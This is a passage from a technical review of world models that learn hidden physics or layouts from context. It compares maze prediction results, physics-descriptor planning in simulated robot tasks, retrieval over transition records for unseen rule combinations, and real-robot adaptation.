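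Forecasting studies, which involve no actions, agree that training on more varied systems helps. *ChaosNexus* (2025) trained a model on many chaotic systems and tested it on new ones. Adding more systems improved the forecasts substantially, while adding more data from the same systems barely helped. The paper cites *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) as earlier evidence for this pattern. The *Panda* model was trained on about 20,000 artificially generated chaotic systems and outperformed general forecasting models on 9,300 unseen ones.

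### Mazes: 10,000 steps of context

The second experiment used randomly generated mazes seen through a camera. Walls, textures, objects, room size and camera height varied, and the model had to predict the next image after each of 17 possible movements. Wang and colleagues built four training sets of 320 million images each, from 32,000 or 128 mazes, with tours of 10,000 or 100 steps.

They report image fidelity as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). With pixel values between 0 and 1,

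PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error).

The table gives the PSNR of next-image predictions after different amounts of context. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. The Dreamer rows show DreamerV3's world model trained on the same data without a policy.

| Model and training set | Seen mazes, 10,000 steps | Unseen, 1 step | Unseen, 100 steps | Unseen, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
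| L2World, 32,000 mazes, long tours | 25.05 | 16.37 | 23.17 | 24.65 |
| L2World, 128 mazes, long tours | 26.00 | 17.54 | 20.96 | 21.52 |
| L2World, 32,000 mazes, short tours | 20.48 | 18.45 | 19.63 | 20.31 |
| L2World, 128 mazes, short tours | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.00 | 19.63 |
| Dreamer, 32,000 mazes, long tours | 21.89 | 16.81 | 21.40 | 22.12 |
| Dreamer, 128 mazes, long tours | 22.43 | 14.26 | 14.09 | 13.50 |

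On unseen mazes, L2World trained on 128 mazes with long tours scored 21.52 dB, against 24.65 dB for the version trained on 32,000, so its squared error was about twice as large. On mazes from the training set, the 128-maze model scored higher, with 26.00 dB against 25.05 dB. The 32,000-maze model did almost equally well on seen and unseen mazes, as expected if it learns each new maze rather than recognising a known one. The 128-maze model shows signs of both, because it did better on mazes it had trained on, but 10,000 steps of context still raised its score on unseen mazes by 4 dB.

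Training on short tours removed most of the benefit of context, even with 32,000 mazes. Dreamer trained on 128 mazes became slightly worse on unseen mazes as the context grew. This could be due to recognition, as it was on the floor, or to errors building up in the recurrent state.

More context eventually stopped helping the 32,000-maze model, which scored 24.66 dB on unseen mazes after 1,000 steps and 24.65 dB after 10,000, although the learning bound keeps falling with √T. One possible reason is that the image encoder discards detail that no context can restore. Wang and colleagues also attribute some of the model's worst long-range predictions to blur. The large training set helped less when the model had to predict eight images ahead from its own outputs. After 10,000 steps of context, the 32,000-maze model scored 18.72 dB and the model trained on fewer mazes scored 17.65 dB, but after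 ten steps the 32,000-maze model scored lower, at 15.83 dB against 16.64 dB.

These scores measure images, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent could use the predictions to find its way.

### Long contexts after training on short tours

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on tours of simulated houses from ProcTHOR, each 2,000 steps long, and tested them in unseen houses with contexts of up to 10,000 steps. After fine-tuning on 5,000 tours, the model pretrained on 32,000 mazes improved slightly as the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, from 21.89 to 22.04 dB, while the model pretrained on 128 mazes worsened from 20.94 to 16.46 dB.

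With 40,000 tours, the 32,000-maze model did better at 1,000 steps, reaching 25.40 dB, but fell to 23.94 dB at 10,000 steps, where its squared error was about 40% higher. The new data did not train the model to predict accurately beyond step 2,000, and training on more of these short tours seems to have weakened the long-range accuracy it had learned from the maze tours. Fine-tuning such a model for a long deployment therefore requires tours about as long as the deployment.

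Disturbing the context also helps to separate the two modes. Wang and colleagues report on their conference slides that environment learning is more sensitive than recognition to such disturbances. The formulas suggest the same, since a model that recognises its environment still has its stored dynamics.

Shuffling is one such disturbance, and its harm should depend on the context's form. L2World reads one continuous sequence in which the result of each action is the next image, so shuffling would separate actions from their results. Yan and colleagues' model reads complete records in any order, so only changes within a record matter. When Yan and colleagues moved the actions from one record to another, accuracy on unseen pairs of rules fell from 69.1% to 40.2%. Moving the resulting images lowered it to 29.2%, slightly below the 31.8% the model reached without context.

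### Walls compared with masses

A maze's layout fits the definition of a context. It stays fixed during an episode, a single camera image does not reveal it, and it changes what an action does, because "forward" moves the agent in a corridor but not at a wall. The agent therefore has to learn a layout through interaction, as it does a mass. Wang and colleagues present the two experiments as evidence that in-context learning covers both spatial memory and adaptation to physical constants.

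The maze models benefited from hundreds of steps, while the cart-pole models needed only tens, because evidence accumulates differently in the two environments. A cart's mass affects every push, so a few pushes anywhere on the track are enough to predict the others. A wall affects only the places next to it, so exploring one corridor reveals little about the next, and a model has to learn about most of the 225 cells in a 15 × 15 grid separately.

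For the same reason, mazes are the better test of learning. Even 32,000 mazes are a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, so a new maze has no close match in the training set, and a model that predicts it well must have taken the layout from the context. But success on unseen mazes is weak evidence that a model can handle unseen friction or mass. The model can succeed largely by storing what it saw at each place and recalling it on the next visit, which is close to the counting formula and does not require applying a physical law to a new parameter value. The new mazes also came from the same generator as the training mazes, so they involve no extrapolation comparable to an 8 kg cart after training on 1 to 4 kg.

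*Before We Adapt* makes a related distinction between a task's physical and behavioural contexts. Each room of its four-room world has its own physical context and covers a different range of positions, but "forward" follows the same rule in all of them.

Yan and colleagues tested the effects of layout and rules separately in their grid world, where the layout is visible and the rules of movement are hidden. Context recorded in a different layout under the right rules gave the same accuracy as context from the test layout, and nearly the same navigation success (40.8% against 42.3%). Context from the test layout under the wrong rules was worse than no context. Their model therefore used the context to infer the rules, whereas L2World's gains in the mazes came mostly from remembering the place.

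## Visual world models prompted with interaction from the test scene

A camera image shows where an object is, but rarely what it weighs or how easily it slides. Two projects from late 2026 address this by recording exploratory actions in the test scene, along with their results, and giving the recording to a frozen world model as an extra input. Luo and colleagues compress the recording into one vector, while Yan and colleagues' model looks up individual transitions in the recording.

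### Predicting image features instead of pixels

Both projects build on world models that predict a compact description of the next image. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a pretrained image network, as a frozen encoder. In the version that Luo and colleagues adopt, DINOv2 divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A transformer, trained on recordings without rewards, predicts these features for the next image from the last three images and actions. To plan, the agent receives a picture of the goal and uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions that minimise ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final features ẑ_T and the goal's features z_g.

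Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder together with the predictor, which creates a risk of collapse. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect and useless. Their loss therefore has a second term:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

SIGReg projects a batch of image vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises projections that do not follow a standard normal distribution, so mapping every image to the same vector incurs a large penalty. LeWM, the model trained with SIGReg, has 15 million parameters and represents an image with 192 numbers, compared with about 75,000 for DINO-WM. It plans up to 48 times faster.

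Neither model has a separate input for hidden physics. If a block's centre of mass differs between scenes, it can seldom be inferred from three frames, so the prediction drifts towards an average over the training scenes.

### Training a descriptor without physical labels

PhysiCalWorld, the method of Luo and colleagues, adds a context encoder g to either model. The encoder reads a clip of 12 images and the actions taken between them, and outputs a context latent u of 64 numbers, which the researchers call a physics descriptor token:

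u = g(o₁, a₁, …, o₁₂, a₁₂),

ẑ_{t+1} = f(z_{t−2}, a_{t−2}, …, z_t, a_t, u).

The encoder reduces each image to the positions of 64 learned keypoints. A small transformer then combines the keypoints and actions across the clip. The clip's 12 images span several seconds (5.5 s in the block-pushing task).

Training requires recordings grouped so that all the episodes in a group share the same physics. For each training example, the method picks a group and takes a short segment to predict from one episode and the clip from another. The clip therefore cannot reveal the segment's future, and the physics is the main thing the two have in common. The descriptor is trained only on the squared error between predicted and actual features. Evans and colleagues trained their encoder on the same principle in 2022, using physical states instead of images.

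The tests used four simulated environments. In Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block whose centre of mass varies. Reacher is a two-joint arm with varying damping in each joint. In BeerPong, a robot throws a ball that must bounce off a table into a cup, and the damping of the bounce varies. In FetchSlide, a robot strikes a puck that must stop at a target, and the puck's mass, the table's friction and the air drag all vary. For each environment, Luo and colleagues drew 150 configurations, trained on 135, and tested on the other 15 with 75 planning tasks.

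All 150 configurations came from the same ranges, so the main tests measure interpolation. BeerPong varies a single number between 10 and 40, and the 135 training values are about 0.2 apart on average, so recognising the nearest training configuration would be enough.

### Planning with and without the clip

The table gives planning success in per cent for versions of DINO-WM that receive different information about the scene. The last column gives the time to compute one plan for Push-T.

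| Information about the scene | Push-T | Reacher | BeerPong | FetchSlide | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 images | 53.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 26.7 | 32.7 s |
| Last 15 images | 54.7 | 56.0 | 50.7 | 24.0 | 44.0 s |
| Clip, as raw images | 58.7 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 54.7 | 323.1 s |
| Clip, as descriptor | 62.7 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 s |
| Clip, as estimated parameters | 57.3 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 32.6 s |
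| True parameters | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 32.6 s |

With the descriptor, the model solved 27 more of the 75 tasks on BeerPong and 22 more on FetchSlide. It solved only seven more on each of Push-T and Reacher, which could be chance, and the results include no spread across training runs. But adding the descriptor to LeWM also raised success in all four environments, including from 48.0% to 61.3% on Push-T and from 60.0% to 64.0% on Reacher.

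The difference between the environments probably comes from feedback. Once the ball or puck has left the robot, the robot cannot correct its path. Ignoring air drag, a puck that starts at 1 m/s slides 1.67 m at the lowest friction in the FetchSlide range and 1.17 m at the highest, while success requires stopping within 3 cm of the target. A planner that assumes average friction will usually miss. The clip in these two environments is also very close to the task, since it shows one random throw or strike and the agent then has to hit a new target.

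On Push-T and Reacher, the agent can observe the result and plan again. If unexpected damping makes every planned arm movement fall 30% short, 30% of the distance remains after one plan, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. Luo and colleagues allowed up to two further plans. On Reacher, this raised the success rate of plain DINO-WM from 52.0% to 82.7%, and of the version with the descriptor from 61.3% to 93.3%. The version with 15 images of history reached 96.0%. Replanning helped little on Push-T, where the version with the descriptor stayed ahead, at 68.0% against 56.0%.

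### Longer history, raw frames or physical parameters

A longer window of recent images seems the simplest way to supply evidence about the dynamics, but it barely improved on plain DINO-WM when the agent had only one plan. This is probably because the agent starts a task with a single image of the scene, and as the model predicts further ahead, the window fills with its own predictions, which contain no new evidence about the physics. When Luo and colleagues instead gave the models real images at every step and had them predict only the next one, longer history did best on Reacher. Its overlap between the predicted and true arm (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) was 77.9%, against 71.3% for the descriptor. When the models predicted a whole episode from the first image, the descriptor did better, with 51.0% against 41.5% for longer history.

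Feeding the clip to the predictor as raw images gave almost the same planning success as the descriptor (193 of the 300 tasks against 195) but took ten times as much computation. The twelve extra images add 2,352 patches to the 588 that the predictor already processes, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length. Each plan repeats this extra computation across 9,000 imagined action sequences, whereas the descriptor is computed once, in 2.3 milliseconds. Even with the descriptor, DINO-WM took over half a minute to plan 2.5 s of pushing.

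The comparison may understate how well raw images work. Luo and colleagues trained the raw-image version for only five passes through the Push-T data, compared with ten for the descriptor, and for only three passes on BeerPong, to keep the total computing time similar. It still had the best score on BeerPong apart from the version with the true parameters. They suggest that access to the full clip helps because the bounce takes up so few frames.

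The version with estimated parameters uses an encoder of the same design, trained to output the true damping or friction, and passes those estimates to the predictor. It solved 205 of the 300 tasks, ten more than the descriptor, with most of the difference on FetchSlide. Labels therefore seem worth using when researchers know which parameters vary and can label the training data. All the training data here came from simulators, which supply such labels automatically. The descriptor's main advantage is that it can learn from unlabelled real recordings, but these experiments did not test that.

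More accurate images again did not always mean better control. On FetchSlide, the predicted puck overlapped the true puck more with the descriptor than with the estimated parameters (73.8% against 69.6%), but the descriptor solved ten fewer tasks. The overlap is measured over the whole slide, while success depends only on where the puck stops. A puck 10 cm wide that stops 3 cm from its predicted position still overlaps the prediction by 45% when seen from directly above.

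### Outside the training range

On Reacher, with damping inside the training range, the version with the true parameters solved 86.7% of the tasks and the version with the descriptor solved 61.3%. Luo and colleagues then moved one joint's damping beyond the training range. Predictions based on the true value deteriorated sharply, while those based on the descriptor did not. In one example, the model with the true value predicted well for seven frames. Its images then blurred, and from the twelfth frame they were almost uniformly blue, with no visible arm.

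This failure comes more from the network's input than from the physics it learned. Damping has no effect on the background, so a model that only misjudged the arm's motion would still have drawn the table. The unfamiliar number apparently disturbed the whole computation. The descriptor comes from images of an arm that moves somewhat more or less than usual, and the encoder may turn them into a vector similar to those from training. DALI's inferred context similarly beat the true context outside the training range. Luo and colleagues did not try a model that limits the true value to its training range before using it, which would have been a fairer comparison. The test measured only prediction, in one environment and along one parameter, so it does not show whether planning succeeds outside the range.

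### Looking up transitions for unseen combinations of rules

The world model of Yan and colleagues keeps the evidence in separate pieces instead of compressing it into one descriptor. Its context is a set of K records, each with an image o_i, an action a_i and the next image o_i′. One network turns each record into a vector m_i, another turns the current image and action into a query q, and the prediction is

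ẑ′ = P(q, Attention(q, {m₁, …, m_K})).

The attention step averages the records, weighting each by how well it matches the query. A query about the command "up" can therefore draw mainly on records in which the agent received that command. Like LeWM, the model is trained on prediction error and SIGReg.

In MechanismGrid, the main environment, an agent moves on a 17 × 17 grid with obstacles, and hidden rules change the effect of its five commands. Training covered nine single rules, such as a rotation that turns "up" into "right", or a wind that pushes the agent one extra cell down on every move. The tests combined two rules. Together, the rotation and the wind make "up" move the agent diagonally down and to the right. None of the nine training rules has this effect on "up", so the model cannot succeed just by recognising a stored rule. With 256 records from random actions, accuracy on ten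 unseen pairs of rules rose from 31.6% to 69.3%.

The model also does more than copy the most similar transition in its context. Yan and colleagues built a baseline that finds this transition with the same image encoder and reuses its outcome. In a separate study that withheld one rule at a time, the world model beat this baseline on all 13 rules. For a 90° rotation, the world model scored 98.9% and the baseline 71.2%.

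They then altered the context to find out which information the model uses. These tests used the unseen pairs of rules, with 256 records in every row except the one without context.

| Context | Prediction accuracy (%) | Navigation success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| Wrong rule, same layout | 22.0 | 2.4 |
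| Actions moved to other records | 40.2 | 7.4 |
| Resulting images moved to other records | 29.2 | 6.5 |
| One record repeated | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Records in reverse order | 69.1 | 42.3 |

Records that showed a wrong rule did harm, which means the model follows the records even when they mislead it. Moving the actions to other records still left a small gain in accuracy, probably for two reasons. The agent chose its actions at random from five, so about a fifth of the records would still have had the correct action by chance. The image pairs also stayed intact, and a diagonal step in any of them is evidence of wind. This partial information did not raise navigation success above the level without context.

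Some tests used values of a physical parameter outside the training range. In PointMass, an agent pushes a mass with a force multiplied by a hidden gain, and a negative gain reverses the direction. Training used gains of −3, −2, 2 and 3, and the tests used −4 and 4. With 256 records as context, the model picked the correct next image out of 64 candidates 32.9% of the time, against 11.7% without context. Navigation success rose from 21.9% to 47.9% for a gain of −4 and from 10.4% to 53.1% for a gain of 4. The context clearly helped, although the model still picked the wrong image about two-thirds of the time.

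The clearest failure was on the gate that blocks horizontal movement on even rows. Context raised accuracy over all queries from 66.8% to 87.3%, but on the moves that the gate should have stopped, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model had relevant evidence, since training had included gates on odd rows and the context records kept blocked moves. It seems to have learned from the records that "left" moves the agent left and applied this everywhere.

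### More training and compositional overfitting

Yan and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining makes a fixed context more useful. They trained models with 20,000 to 790,000 parameters on 14 compute budgets, the largest about 5,000 times the smallest, and kept the model with the lowest training loss at each budget. At the smallest budget, accuracy on unseen pairs was 30.5% with or without context. At the largest, it was 69.1% with 256 records and 34.6% without, a benefit of 34.5 points. In KeyDoor, a second grid environment where the agent must collect a key to open a door, the benefit grew by 75.7 points from the smallest budget to the largest, perhaps partly because its training set included some combinations of rules as well as single rules.

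In MechanismGrid navigation, by contrast, the benefit of context fell from 45.9 points at an intermediate budget to 26.6 at the largest. At high budgets, prediction error in the model's latent space also rose for unseen pairs of rules, while it kept falling on the training data.

Yan and colleagues call this compositional overfitting. The error on new data kept falling when the rules were familiar and rose only for new combinations, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model does worse even on new data of the same kind as its training data. They compared the third and fourth quarters of training in six models of different sizes. In one model with about 375,000 parameters, the error fell by 27% both on the training data and on new maps with familiar rules, but rose by 22% on unseen pairs. The same pattern appeared in five of the six models. A change in the scale of the latent space cannot explain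 this pattern, because the same encoder produced the features for all three measurements.

Prediction accuracy, meanwhile, stayed near 70%. This metric counts a prediction as correct if the true next image is the closest match among the candidates, so a moderate error in the predicted latent often doesn't change the score. But a planner feeds the predicted latent back into the model several times, and the same error can grow. During compositional overfitting, a developer who watches only the loss on familiar rules would see steady improvement and keep training.

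### Separating prediction from goal scoring

A planner can fail because its world model predicts the wrong outcome or because the planner scores a correct prediction badly. Yan and colleagues score predictions with a small network that estimates the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent. To separate the two kinds of failure, they built an oracle planner with the same world model and search. It matches each predicted latent to the closest image in a library of all possible states, then looks up that state's true distance to the goal. A deployed agent would not have this information, so the oracle is only a diagnostic.

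The table shows results for rules withheld from training, with 256 records of context and all figures in per cent.

| Withheld rule | Prediction accuracy | Success, learned distance | Success, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 98.9 | 65.1 | 99.5 |
| Left–right reflection | 99.0 | 49.5 | 96.9 |
| Steps of two cells | 87.8 | 8.9 | 40.6 |
| Steps of three cells | 67.3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |

For rotation and reflection, nearly all the failures come from scoring. The world model predicts almost every move correctly, and navigation is almost perfect when the oracle scores those predictions. The distance network receives no context, and in this study it learned from distances counted in ordinary one-cell moves, so it cannot adjust to a rule that changes step length. For longer steps, prediction errors also contribute to the failures. The planner looks four moves ahead, and if errors are independent,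 an accuracy of 87.8% per move leaves only 59% of four-move predictions entirely correct.

The oracle also helps explain the decline at high budgets. In KeyDoor, the oracle reached nearly 100% success with 256 records at the larger budgets, far above the learned distance, so scoring was the main obstacle. In MechanismGrid, navigation declined even with the oracle, which suggests that the world model's predictions were a cause and is consistent with the rise in latent error. Because the oracle replaces both the reading of the latent and the distance estimate, these results cannot separate the losses from each step.

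### Evidence from real robots

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested their models on a real robot. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* provides the closest real-world evidence. It also uses a latent world model to plan towards a goal image, but adapts the model by training small added networks on data from the test scene. A Franka arm had to push a box to a target, with 30 runs per condition. The frozen model succeeded in 86.7% of runs with an ordinary box, in none when a hidden weight shifted the box's centre of mass, and in 3.3% when a cloth under half of the track made the friction uneven. After training on three episodes (24 images in total), the adapted model succeeded in 90% of runs with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth.

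The size of the collapse suggests that hidden physics matters at least as much on real robots as in the simulated tests. The study also found a case in simulation where accurate prediction did not lead to control. The researchers trained one set of added networks on the ordinary box and another on the box with the hidden weight. On recorded pushes, the networks trained on the ordinary box achieved 95.3% of the other set's reduction in prediction error for the side camera and 71.7% for the wrist camera. When the robot had to push the weighted box, it succeeded in 6.0% of runs with the networks trained on the ordinary box and 72.0% with those trained on the weighted box. Most of the prediction error was unrelated to the weight, but the small part that was related determined whether the robot could steer the box.

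Adapting networks by training can worsen their performance under the original dynamics. The networks adapted to the weighted box succeeded in 54.0% of runs with the ordinary box, against 85.3% for the frozen model. An in-context model would avoid this, because the robot would record a new clip without changing the model's weights. However, the adapted model needed no earlier experience of varied physics, whereas PhysiCalWorld trained on 13,635 simulated episodes for Push-T alone, across 135 configurations.

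*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead models the missing physics explicitly. It starts from a physics engine and has an agent write code for whatever the engine omits, such as wind or drying glue. The agent chooses experiments to test its hypotheses and estimates the unknown quantities by Bayesian inference. On a physical robot, it learned the wind forces and domino masses that it needed for a manipulation task. A formula with an estimated mass can apply to masses far from those already seen, whereas a learned descriptor may not. However, the method needs an engine that can represent the scene. Real-robot tests of in-context learning, such as those in *In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control*, have so far mainly involved new camera positions.

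### What the recordings must provide

PhysiCalWorld needs training recordings grouped by physical configuration. A laboratory can produce these groups by recording many episodes before changing the object or surface. Video collected elsewhere rarely comes grouped this way, but Luo and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might find the groups by clustering recordings with similar dynamics. A single long recording could also serve as a group if the physical configuration stays the same throughout.

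Informative clips are harder to record for some tasks than for others. Random torques are enough for Reacher, because every torque moves the arm. On Push-T, a randomly moving pusher seldom touches the block, so Luo and colleagues used a policy trained to push it. They used the same policy to collect the training data. For a new task, someone has to know in advance which kind of contact will be informative, because the method does not choose exploratory actions based on what the model is still uncertain about.

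Both projects also assume that the physics stays fixed after the recording. If a robot records a clip with an empty gripper and then picks up a load, the clip no longer reflects the current dynamics. An outdated clip may be worse than none, as records from the wrong rule were in MechanismGrid. Luo and colleagues propose updating the descriptor during the task. A robot could also compare its predictions with the camera images and record a new clip when the error rises sharply.
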